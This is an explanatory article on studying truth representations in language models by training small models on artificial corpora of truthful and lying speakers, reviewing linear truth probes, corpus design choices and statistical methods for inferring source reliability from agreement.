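# Training small language models on truthful and lying sources with known ground truth

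## Why researchers train models on a mixture of truth and lies

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Large models learn from enormous collections of web pages, which mix correct statements with unlabelled mistakes, rumours and deliberate lies. To find out what a model can learn from such a mixture, some researchers generate their own training text. They program an artificial world with its own facts and simulated *speakers*, some of whom state the facts correctly while others lie or err. The program that writes the text, the *generator*, records the correct answer to every question (the *ground truth*) and the reliability of every speaker, which nobody has done for the web. The researchers then train a small language model on the text and look for signs that it separates true statements from false ones.

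This work tries to explain why simple classifiers, trained on the numbers that large models compute while reading, can often clearly separate true statements from false ones. It isn't obvious why learning to predict text would lead a model to treat the two differently, since both are text.

### What next-token training rewards

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ over the next token given the tokens before it. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters by small amounts to lower this penalty across the whole collection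 of training text.

Suppose a question appears 100 times in the training text, 70 times with the same wrong answer and 30 times with the right one, and nothing in the surrounding text distinguishes the two cases. If the model gives the wrong answer probability 0.7 and the right one 0.3, its average penalty is about 0.61 (in natural logarithms). If it put 99% on the right answer, the average would be about 3.23. The penalty is always lowest when the model gives each answer the probability with which it occurs, a policy known as *frequency matching*. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar expectation as the classic view of language models, in which a model is most likely to produce the most frequent statement whether or not it is true.

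A model that only matches the frequencies in its corpus can appear to prefer the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives the simplest case, a corpus that answers a question correctly half the time and otherwise gives one of N equally common wrong answers. A frequency-matching model assigns probability 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5/N to each wrong one. With ten possible errors, the correct answer is ten times as likely as any particular error.

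A language model learns which statements are common in a given context, so its answers can change greatly with the prompt. Andreas reviews results from TruthfulQA, a question set that Lin and colleagues published in 2022, in which the most common answer to each question on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, the models gave mostly wrong answers, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if they copied the web more faithfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained any information about the questions themselves. So a hint about who was speaking was enough to make the models give more right answers than they did by default. It is harder to tell whether the models could distinguish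 truth from falsehood independently of the speaker, and most researchers who have tried to find out have looked inside the models.

### Activations, probes and truth directions

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called the token's *activations* at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each one. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers commonly use the point for the full stop at the end of a statement, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence.

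A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on these points to predict some property of the input. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write theirs as

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector of a statement, $\mu$ is the average vector over the training statements, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on statements with the labels "true" and "false" sets the weights $w$. These weights form a vector too, so they pick out a direction in the space, and a statement counts as true if it lies far enough along it. When true and false statements separate along such a direction, researchers call it a *truth direction*. The language model itself does not change at any point, since the probe only reads from it.

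The researcher has to supply the labels, which is a limitation when nobody knows which statements are true. Label-free elicitation avoids this. A typical method takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as a sentence and its negation, and searches for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two statements in each pair, without using any information about which one is true. The best-known version is contrast-consistent search.

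The best-known evidence for truth directions comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote plain, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", "The city of Baghdad is in China") and fed them to LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, the activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers also classified Spanish-to-English translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. They also altered the activations while the model judged whether translations were true or false. With one kind of probe direction, adding the direction to false statements moved the 13-billion-parameter model 85% of the way towards treating them as true, and subtracting it from true statements moved the model 97% of the way towards treating them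 as false. The direction therefore has some influence on what the model does. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later reached over 95% accuracy with a linear classifier in all the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B.

A probe may be detecting the wording of statements rather than their truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by training a classifier on the words alone, with no access to the model. On the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, this classifier scored 0.49, which is chance, while the published probes scored 0.97, so wording cannot explain their result. The probes did poorly on another transfer, from "x is larger than y" to "x is smaller than y". There the word-based classifier got every item backwards (0.00), presumably because a large number in first place signals truth in one set and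 falsehood in the other. The 13-billion-parameter probe scored 0.07 and the 70-billion-parameter one 0.55.

Poulis and colleagues found a similar reversal inside a single model. From the fourth layer on, their probes separated simple true and false statements about cities almost perfectly. But when the same kind of statement contained the word "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 labeled nearly all the true ones false and the false ones true. This problem went away only in the middle layers. A researcher who stopped at layer 6 and tested only affirmative sentences would have wrongly concluded that the probe had found a truth direction. When a statement's truth depended on counting through a list or on arithmetic, the separation appeared in later layers and generalized less well.

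The separation also depends on familiar phrasing. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) started with simple statements that their probes sorted very well (a score of at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance), then added typos, reversed the word order or translated the sentences. The scores fell steadily as the text grew less like ordinary training text. The researchers trained new probes on the altered sentences, so the scores fell because true and false statements had moved closer together in the model's activations, not because the probes had learned the old wording.

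### Why web text cannot settle what the probes found

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training examples. If the true statements are also more probable, better written or more often repeated, a probe may follow any of those features and still score well. Marks and Tegmark report strong correlations of this kind in their own statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a sentence about a city's location correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to it, and for Spanish translations the correlation was 0.95. A probe that detected only how probable the text was would therefore appear to detect truth on either set.

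Marks and Tegmark tested in two ways whether their probes detect only how probable a statement is. First, they used negated sentences, for which the correlation between truth and probability becomes negative (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations), because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Second, they trained probes on text that had no truth value and differed only in whether its last token was likely or unlikely. Those probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on sets where truth and probability diverge. These results are good evidence that the models' activations carry something about truth beyond plausibility, but they do not identify what it is. Marks and Tegmark concede that, because they used only uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from similar properties such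 as being commonly believed.

More recent tests have been harder for the probes to pass. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three sets of examples in which false answers have a feature that normally accompanies true ones. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". In another, a scoring rule that rewards false answers makes the false answer the likelier continuation. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on examples in which instructions conflict with the correct answer, passed all three, so the failures seem to be due largely to the training examples. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also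 lists as a limitation that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than truth.

Researchers could keep building tests of this kind to rule out rival features one by one, but the list has no end as long as the model learned from the web. Ravfogel and colleagues name style, topic and frequency as features that correlate with truth in natural text. Reference works use a formal style and are mostly accurate. Some topics attract more false claims than others. Accurate statements about well-known things recur thousands of times, so a model could do well on cities and capitals by frequency alone.

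To separate truth from common belief, researchers need claims that many people get wrong, along with the correct answers. The correct answer is easy to supply for the location of Paris, but for a disputed claim in medicine or politics the answer key is also disputed, and a probe that disagrees with it might be misreading the model or might be right. A less discussed problem is that, even with a perfect answer key, researchers can't say what frequency matching predicts without knowing how often, and in what contexts, each answer occurred in the training text. Developers seldom release that text, so Haller and colleagues had to estimate how far a sentence departed from the training data by how improbable the model rated it.

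An artificial corpus removes both obstacles. A researcher who writes the generator can give true and false statements the same style and frequency, or make them differ by a chosen amount, and can calculate exactly what a frequency-matching model would do.

### Andreas's incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas's 2022 paper describes an early experiment of this type, apparently the first complete one. He asked whether a model that learns from many authors who contradict one another can still model each author. He imagined an encyclopedia written by a committee with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, who includes only what he believes.

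Andreas generated 10,000 such documents of ten propositions each and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is a neural network that reads one token at a time and keeps a record of what it has read in a fixed-size list of numbers, in this case 512, called its hidden state. The training text marked where each document began and ended but did not identify its author.

He first had the model write its own documents. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The generator produced each type a third of the time. The small surplus of O-type documents may be sampling noise, but an imperfect copy of the generator would also tend to produce too many, because a single stray B proposition turns an A-type document into an O-type one. Nearly two thirds of the documents kept to one side for all ten propositions, which would almost never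 happen if the model drew each proposition from the whole encyclopedia regardless of the earlier ones.

Next, Andreas trained a linear model to predict the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token of each document. It was right on 98% of held-out documents, which is about the best possible accuracy under some simple assumptions. Suppose that each proposition is one token, that the sets A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and that authors pick propositions at random. An O-type author will then write five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen, and a reader who has seen only those five will mistake the author for an A-type or B-type. Since a third of the authors are O-type, the best possible reader makes this mistake once in 48 documents and is right 97.9% of the time. If the assumptions hold, the hidden state contained practically all the information about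 the author's type that was in the first five tokens.

The last step tested whether this information affected what the model wrote. Andreas averaged the hidden states from A-type articles and started the model from that average. The model then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions the rest of the time. Nobody had trained it to take instructions about authorship, yet setting its hidden state was enough to make it usually write like one type of author. The world was tiny, but Marks and Tegmark later took the same step with truth in large models, going from reading a property off the activations to steering the output with it.

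Andreas concludes that it makes no sense to credit the model as a whole with a belief about any proposition, because its samples contradict one another. He attributes beliefs only to the individual authors it imitates.

The experiment provides no evidence about truth, because neither A nor B is true in it. Swapping the two labels throughout would leave the encyclopedia's statistics unchanged. Marking A as correct in a private answer key would not help, since the key is not part of the model's training data. The hidden state can therefore encode only which author is writing. The same problem could affect probes of large models. If web authors also fall into recognisable types, and some types are right more often than others, a probe that detected only the author's type would separate many true statements from false ones, even across quite different subjects.

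Researchers can find out whether a model can learn more than that only if the generator makes truth differ from falsehood in the text. Later researchers have tried several ways to do this. Joshi and colleagues proposed that truthful sources share features by which a model can recognise them as a group, and built artificial speakers with and without such a group. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each subject a single correct attribute and replaced it with a random one in the false documents. Krestnikov set the correct solution of a mathematical problem beside a wrong one and varied how systematic the error was. In each case someone had to decide how the liars lie, how often, and whether they agree with one another. A model can learn only the differences between truth and falsehood that these decisions put into the text.

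## Designing the world, the speakers and the documents

A generator can be a short program, but whoever writes it has to decide what the facts are, how reliable each speaker is, how a reader might recognise a speaker, how much one document contains, and how often each question gets a true or a false answer. Researchers have made these choices differently. Joshi and colleagues simulated speakers who sign arithmetic equations, while the corpora of Ravfogel and colleagues and of Krestnikov name no speakers. Two other groups generated text for models that had already been trained on web text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random strings as aliases and wrote definitions of the aliases under two tags, one reliable and one unreliable. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality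 is Favored*, invented people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles or under different source names.

### The facts and their possible answers

The town world is an example small enough to check by hand, which makes the design choices easier to compare. Fifty people live in ten towns, five in each, and each town lies on its own river. The generator stores each person's town and the river that flows past it, for a total of 100 facts with ten possible answers each. Six speakers make statements about these facts. Three give the correct answer 90% of the time, and the other three give it 10% of the time.

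Its facts are arbitrary. Nothing in Ada's name implies that she lives in town 4, so a model can only memorise that fact. The same is true of the 512 subjects of Ravfogel and colleagues, each of which has one of 512 attributes. Arbitrary facts ensure that truth is no simpler than falsehood, but they rule out testing a model on new facts, because no reader could work out the town of a person the text never mentions.

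When facts follow a rule, researchers can test whether a model has learned the rule by asking about cases that were not in its training data. Joshi and colleagues use equations in which each operator symbol has two readings that differ only in a constant, such as x + y + 17 and x + y + 52. They choose at random which reading counts as true, and a model that has learned the rule can answer for new pairs of numbers. The risk is that the true rule may be easier to learn than the false one. The researchers avoided this by giving both readings the same form. In a second experiment, with operators built from the first and last digits of the numbers, they chose readings of similar complexity. They list this matching as a limitation, since the truth in real text may well be easier or harder to model than falsehoods.

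The facts must also be simple enough for a small model. Krestnikov's models, which had up to 86 million parameters, never correctly answered a multi-step arithmetic problem when they wrote the solution themselves. If such a model shows no preference for the right answer, it may simply be unable to do the arithmetic.

Wrong answers should be of the same type as right ones. If a liar said that Ada lives in a river, a model could detect the lie without having learned anything about Ada. When Ravfogel and colleagues moved from abstract symbols to English sentences, they therefore replaced each correct attribute with another from the same relation, such as one language with another.

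A model pretrained on web text has learned facts that the generator never recorded. Li and colleagues limited this problem by inventing 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues rely on outside knowledge in their main corpus, so nobody can calculate the best possible predictor for it. For example, learning that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra helps a model answer what xyz did only if it has already learned that Cleopatra was a queen. They also built a version for a model trained from scratch, in which the generator contains every relevant fact. Each alias stands for a number from 0 to 99, and the model has to say whether that number appears in a list of eight.

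### How reliable each speaker is, and on what

Joshi and colleagues draw a truthful speaker's reliability on each operator at random between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful speaker's between 0 and 0.2. They avoid speakers who are always right or always wrong because real sources are never like that. Also, if truthful speakers never erred, a single false statement would prove that its speaker was untruthful, making speakers much easier to recognise than they are in ordinary text.

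A speaker can be truthful about everything or only about some topics. In the town world, the three truthful speakers are truthful about both towns and rivers, so they share a truthful persona. To find out whether the persona matters, Joshi and colleagues also built a corpus without one, in which four speakers are truthful on separate sets of operators. If the sets do not overlap, at most one speaker in four is truthful on any given operator, and the true reading appears in about 30% of the equations, against 50% in the corpus with a persona. Some of any difference between the two models could then come from how common the truth is. The town world allows a cleaner comparison, in which three speakers are truthful about towns and lie about rivers, and the other three do the reverse. Every question still gets its correct answer half the time, but no speaker is truthful about both topics.

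### Three kinds of falsehood

When a speaker does not give the correct answer, the generator needs a way to pick a wrong one. Here *g(q)* denotes the correct answer to question *q*.

- **Random falsehood:** each false statement draws a fresh answer from all the possible answers except *g(q)*, each equally likely.
- **Systematic falsehood:** a fixed rule *f* assigns one wrong answer *f(q)* to each question, and every false statement about *q* gives that answer, whoever makes it.
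- **Globally consistent falsehood:** the falsehood is systematic, and in addition all the answers *f(q)* are true together in one alternative world that obeys the same general laws as the real one.

In the town world, suppose the towns are numbered from 1 to 10 and each river has the same number as its town. Ada lives in town 4, on river 4. A systematic rule might move every town up by one and every river up by two, starting again at 1 after 10. The liars then always put Ada in town 5 on river 6, which is impossible because river 6 flows past town 6. If the rule moves both up by one, the liars put Ada in town 5 on river 5 and describe a possible world in which everybody lives one town further along.

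| Kind of falsehood | False statements about Ada | Correct answer, all speakers | Each wrong answer, all speakers | What an untruthful speaker gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any other town, any other river, redrawn each time | 50% | About 5.6% (nine answers) | Correct 10%, each wrong answer 10% |
| Systematic | Always town 5, always river 6 | 50% | 50% (one answer) | Correct 10%, the one wrong answer 90% |
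| Globally consistent | Always town 5, always river 5 | 50% | 50% (one answer) | Correct 10%, the one wrong answer 90% |

The last column shows that, with ten possible answers, an untruthful speaker who errs at random gives every answer equally often, including the correct one. His statements therefore contain no information about the facts. Under the other two kinds of falsehood, an untruthful speaker's answers are as predictable as a truthful speaker's.

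Ravfogel and colleagues draw false attributes uniformly from the whole list, including the correct one, so one in 512 "false" statements is accidentally true. This matters more when there are fewer possible answers. With only ten, one "false" statement in ten would be true. Ravfogel and colleagues also concede that uniform errors are unrealistic, because in reality some false versions of a claim are more common than others.

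The false readings of Joshi and colleagues are systematic, and so is Krestnikov's false rule for multiplying out brackets, a(b + c) = ab + c. But Krestnikov's rule is not globally consistent, because it contradicts the rest of arithmetic. With a = 3, b = 2 and c = 5, it gives 11, while adding first and then multiplying gives 21. Krestnikov came closer to global consistency by replacing every name in Wikipedia paragraphs according to one fixed list, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". But renaming can produce truths by accident, as when "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". The designer of an artificial world can check for this.

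Global consistency is meaningful only when facts constrain one another. If the 100 facts were unrelated, any list of wrong answers would describe a possible world, and the last two rows of the table would be the same. The town world includes rivers to create these constraints. Krestnikov also tried a richer world, with 50 entities of four types governed by 15 rules.

A systematic rule can still be too hard for a model to learn. In one series of Krestnikov's corpora, the wrong answer depends on the last digit of one number in the problem, or on the sum of two or three such digits. In another corpus, it depends on the sum of all the visible numbers, and no model learned that rule. A model that hasn't learned the rule can't predict the wrong answer to a new problem, even though the generator never draws at random.

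### How a reader can recognise a speaker

The simplest way to identify a speaker is by name. Joshi and colleagues begin each equation with a token for its speaker, so they can directly test what the model predicts for each one. They acknowledge that a model reading real text has to infer who is speaking from the text itself. When there are only a few names, a model can also memorize each speaker's reliability separately, without learning a general notion of a truthful source.

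A cue marks a type of source without naming an individual. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use two random six-character strings as tags, instead of the word "define", so that the tags have no meaning from the model's earlier training. Li and colleagues try several cues, including writing style, such as that of a newspaper or a novel, and the source's name, taken from one of two lists of invented newspapers. In the hardest version, every text cites the same newspaper, *Global News*, but the volume numbers are below 1,000 for one side and above 1,000 for the other. No single word distinguishes the two sides, so the model has to compare numbers.

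The position of a cue matters because a language model processes text from left to right. A source name at the end of a biography cannot affect how the model processes the claims before it. Li and colleagues used this placement as a control.

The third option is to leave the speaker unmarked. Ravfogel and colleagues' documents and Andreas's encyclopedia contain no names, tags or differences in style, so the only evidence about a speaker is what the speaker says. The main advantage of this design is that a model cannot use vocabulary to separate true documents from false ones. The drawback is that each document must contain more than one statement.

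### How much one document contains

If a document holds a single unmarked statement, a model can't tell who is speaking and can at best match frequencies across the whole corpus. If each document in the town world instead contains two statements by one speaker on different questions, the first statement is evidence about the second, because the two are both true or both false 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for two statements by speakers picked independently.

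Ravfogel and colleagues make this link as strong as possible by drawing once per document, so that either both statements are correct or both have random attributes. To show that something similar happens in real text, they analysed 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the reported events. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). However, these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also counts as "certain-false". The figures therefore show that denials cluster in articles, but do not directly show that false claims do.

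Joshi and colleagues put one signed equation in each document, so the model has to combine what it learns about a speaker from many documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise keep every definition apart from the questions about the same alias. Training programs often join short documents into longer blocks to save computation, which could put a definition next to its question and let the model copy the answer without learning anything lasting. To prevent this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues pad each document to 64 tokens.

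### How often each question occurs, in true and in false form

If the town world's corpus answers each question 1,000 times with random falsehood, about 500 answers are correct and each wrong answer appears about 56 times. Krestnikov's main corpus instead has 5,000 problems with two solutions each, one correct and one wrong, and training passes over it many times. The generator draws each wrong solution at random, but only once, so the model sees it as often as the correct one and never sees the other possible errors. The errors are therefore fixed for problems in the corpus and unpredictable only for problems the model has not seen. Variants of the corpus pair each correct solution with two or four random errors, which lowers the correct share to a third or a fifth.

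Ravfogel and colleagues, by contrast, make 99% of documents true in their main setting. They acknowledge that "truth" in their corpus means the attribute that is frequent for a subject.

Li and colleagues separate reliability from frequency by dividing their invented people into two sets. For the first set, the corpus contains one biography from source A, a conflicting one from source B, and neutral texts that support one or the other, for example nine for A and one for B. For the second set, it contains only one biography from each source. If the trained model prefers A's version of the people in the second set, it must have carried over something about the source, because each version of those people appears only once.

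The five designs compare as follows.

| Design | Facts | How a reader can tell who speaks | One document | How often the truth appears | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed arithmetic equations (Joshi and colleagues) | 8 to 20 operators in the main experiment, each with a true and a false reading | A token for each of four speakers | One equation | 80–100% for a truthful speaker, 0–20% for an untruthful one | Systematic |
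| Subject–attribute pairs (Ravfogel and colleagues) | 512 subjects, each with one of 512 attributes | Only from the first statement | Two statements, both true or both random | 99% in the main setting | Random |
| Maths problems solved rightly and wrongly (Krestnikov) | 5,000 problems, on average 12 possible errors each | No separate speakers | One worked solution | 50%, or a third or a fifth in variants | Random or systematic |
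| Tagged alias definitions (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | 4,000 famous people, six questions each | A random tag before each definition | One definition, or one question with its answer | Always under one tag, never under the other; less strict in a variant | One wrong person per alias |
| Invented biographies (Li and colleagues) | 1,000 people, five attributes each | Style, source name or volume number | One biography | Set by neutral texts, from an even split to nine to one | One rival version per person |

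### Common design faults

The most common fault is that the truth is the most frequent answer. Balancing the speakers does not prevent this when falsehoods are random. In the town world, the correct answer is then nine times as common as any particular wrong one. They would be equally common only if the speakers were right 10% of the time on average. Splitting answers evenly between the truth and one systematic falsehood removes the difference.

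Wrong answers are often shorter than correct ones. A model's probability for a string is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Krestnikov's false rule writes "ab + c" where the correct answer is "ab + ac", and across the corpus the systematic errors were on average 0.58 characters shorter. This difference was enough to pull the correct answers slightly below half of the probability. An earlier draft of the paper had attributed that result to the simplicity of the false rules. In the Wikipedia corpus, by contrast, the false paragraphs were about 28 characters longer, and only 1% of the pairs matched in length. The town world avoids the problem if every town and river name is exactly one token.

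Test questions can also leak into the training text. Joshi and colleagues generate equations for every combination of speaker, operator and pair of numbers, then put a random 70% into training. If each combination occurs once, there is a 97% chance that the training data includes at least one other speaker's answer to the sum in a given test equation. This is harmless for testing whether the model keeps speakers apart, but the test is weak evidence of how well the model handles new sums. In one set of experiments, Krestnikov used a code computed from the numbers in each problem to assign it to training or testing, so both solutions to a problem were always in the same set.

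Information can leak indirectly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues noticed that "born on 20 July 356 BC" identifies Alexander the Great almost as well as a definition would, so they replaced exact dates with centuries or decades. They note that some information still leaks, since a person born in the 18th century died in the 18th or 19th, and they are not sure the precaution was necessary.

Using one sequence of random numbers both to create problems and to choose errors can distort comparisons between corpora. The generator in one of Krestnikov's experiments did this. Drawing random errors used up numbers from the sequence, so the corpus with random errors had different problems from the corpus with rule-based errors. As a result, the models may have differed in how well they learned the mathematics. Separate sequences would have kept the problems identical.

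For arbitrary facts, a designer can hold back combinations of speaker and question. Holding back the facts themselves would leave the model nothing to learn them from. In the town world, for example, one truthful and one untruthful speaker never mention the last ten people, while the other four speakers still answer questions about them and are correct half the time. After training, the researcher gives the model the name of one of the two held-back speakers and the start of a statement about one of those people, then checks which answer it predicts.

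## What the text alone can reveal about who is truthful

Once researchers have fixed the generator's probabilities, they can calculate, before training any model, what an ideal learner would infer from the corpus. This learner reads unlimited text, knows in general how the speakers behave and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but never sees the answer key. Its performance is a ceiling, so if a small model seems to beat it, the corpus probably has a leak.

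### Inferring the speaker from earlier statements

Suppose a document in the town world contains several statements by one unnamed speaker, and suppose for the moment that the learner already knows where everyone lives. At the start, the speaker is equally likely to be truthful (right 90% of the time) or untruthful (right 10% of the time). The first statement turns out to be true. By Bayes' rule,

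$$P(\text{truthful} \mid \text{true statement}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

The probability that the next statement is also true is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, up from 0.5.

The gain can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a statement is true with probability $p$, the uncertainty about it is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at 0.5 and about 0.68 bits at 0.82. A learner who knew the speaker for certain would still face 0.47 bits, because a truthful speaker errs one time in ten. So a single statement removes about 60% of the uncertainty that knowing the speaker could remove.

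Each further true statement multiplies the odds that the speaker is truthful by nine, and each false one divides them by nine. After two true statements, the odds are 81 to 1 and the next statement is true with probability 0.89. After one true and one false statement, the odds return to their starting value.

The learner also has to predict the answer itself, which is harder under random falsehood because there are nine possible wrong towns. Its uncertainty about the next answer is 2.58 bits before it has read anything. A true first statement lowers this to 1.25 bits. A false one raises it to 3.28 bits, close to the 3.32 bits of a random choice among ten towns, because the speaker is now probably someone whose answers contain no information. The average reduction is again 0.32 bits, so a model can predict better by keeping track of truth within a document.

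Andreas argues that prediction on real text calls for the same inference. To continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else a person with this odd belief would say. He cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings. A single number inside the trained model predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Reviewers disagreed with one another, but each review was mostly consistent, so its opening words helped predict the rest.

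The calculation for the town world assumed that the learner already knew the facts. In practice, the learner has to get them from the same speakers whose reliability it is trying to judge.

### Recovering reliability from agreement

Statisticians met this circular problem in medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes when compiling patient records, without knowing the patients' true responses. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority's, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Later work on "truth discovery" applies the same idea to conflicting websites and databases. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues,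 2015) describes the general principle that a source is rated as reliable if it often provides true information, and information is judged true if reliable sources support it.

Both literatures usually assume that sources err independently, so that given the true answer, one source's mistake makes another's no more likely. To see why this helps, suppose three sources answer yes/no questions correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The learner doesn't know these rates and can only count how often each pair of sources agrees.

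| Pair of sources | Agree | Disagree | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| 90% and 70% | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| 80% and 70% | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, rescale each accuracy $p$ to $a = 2p - 1$, which is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The three sources then have $a_1 = 0.8$, $a_2 = 0.6$ and $a_3 = 0.4$. If errors are independent, the last column of the table is the product of the two rescaled accuracies, for example 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Three products are enough to find three unknowns:

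$$a_1^2 = \frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

So $a_1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The first choice gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Sources who are usually wrong also agree often, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The two solutions predict every combination of votes equally well, so more data would not help the learner choose between them. With only two sources, the learner could not even narrow the accuracies to two solutions, since two sources that are each about 85% accurate would also produce 0.48.

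If a source can be better at "yes" questions than at "no" questions, there are seven unknowns: how common each answer is, and two accuracies for each of the three sources. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) shows that the learner then needs the frequencies of all eight voting patterns, not just pairwise agreement. There are still two solutions. In *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (2020), Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues applied the method to 7,400 predictions by three classifiers and got accuracies on one of the two classes of either 0.887, 0.885 and 0.863 or 0.110, 0.119 and 0.100. They chose the first set because well-designed classifiers probably beat chance. The true values were 0.884, 0.880 and 0.864.

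The two-step method of Dawid and Skene makes the same choice implicitly, through its starting point. In the three-source example, starting from the majority's answers leads to the first solution, while starting from the opposite answers leads to its mirror image, which fits the data just as well.

### Coordinated liars

This method fails to recover accuracies when sources share their mistakes. Suppose one source answers independently and is right 90% of the time, while two others read from a common script that is right 60% of the time. The two readers always agree with each other, so their entry in the last column is 1. Each agrees with the independent source 58% of the time, which gives 0.16. The same formulas rate the two readers as perfect and the independent source as right 58% of the time, so the least accurate sources are ranked highest. The votes alone can't expose the error, because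 three independent sources with the estimated accuracies would produce the same pattern of votes.

In other cases the method does give a warning. For one dataset, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues obtained an impossible accuracy of 1.001 for one classifier, and they count this as an advantage over methods that always return a best fit. But the classifier's true accuracy was 0.916, and an estimate of 0.999 would have raised no warning. On another dataset, which they list as a success, the estimates were between 0.60 and 0.67 when all three true accuracies were about 0.71. Estimates that look possible are therefore weak evidence that the classifiers' errors were independent.

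Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, study a "cartel" of sources that all promote the same false set of answers. Their method finds the strongest pattern in the table of pairwise agreements and weights each source by how well it fits. When the cartel's answers are unrelated to the truth, the method ignores the cartel as long as the honest sources form the stronger pattern. In simulations with 100 sources, it was almost perfect when 20% belonged to a cartel, while majority voting did clearly worse. Every method failed once the cartel was large enough.

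A cartel can win without being a majority. In their formulas, a group's strength is the sum of its members' squared rescaled accuracies, where a cartel member's accuracy is how faithfully it follows the cartel's answers. If honest sources are right 70% of the time, each contributes 0.4² = 0.16. If cartel members follow their script 95% of the time, each contributes 0.9² = 0.81. Among 100 sources, 17 cartel members would then outweigh 83 honest ones. Consistency matters more than group size here, and liars who share a script can easily be more consistent than honest people who make their own mistakes.

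Sources can make the same mistakes without conspiring. On some real datasets, Parisi and colleagues found that many of their 33 machine-learning programs made identical errors because the examples were similar to one another. Web authors also share mistakes because they copy from each other. According to Li, Gao and colleagues, researchers detect copying by looking for sources that share many mistakes, since independent sources would rarely make the same ones. This doesn't work when the copied source is accurate. It also requires some idea of which answers are wrong, so the algorithms have to estimate the copying and the truth together.

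### When truth and falsehood are interchangeable

In the town world with globally consistent falsehood, the false claims are fully coordinated. Three speakers usually put Ada in town 4 on river 4, and the other three usually put her in town 5 on river 5. Two speakers agree 82% of the time if they are from the same group and 18% of the time if they are from different groups. From these figures an ideal learner can work out who belongs to which group, what each group claims about all 100 facts and how often each speaker departs from his group's version, but not which group is truthful.

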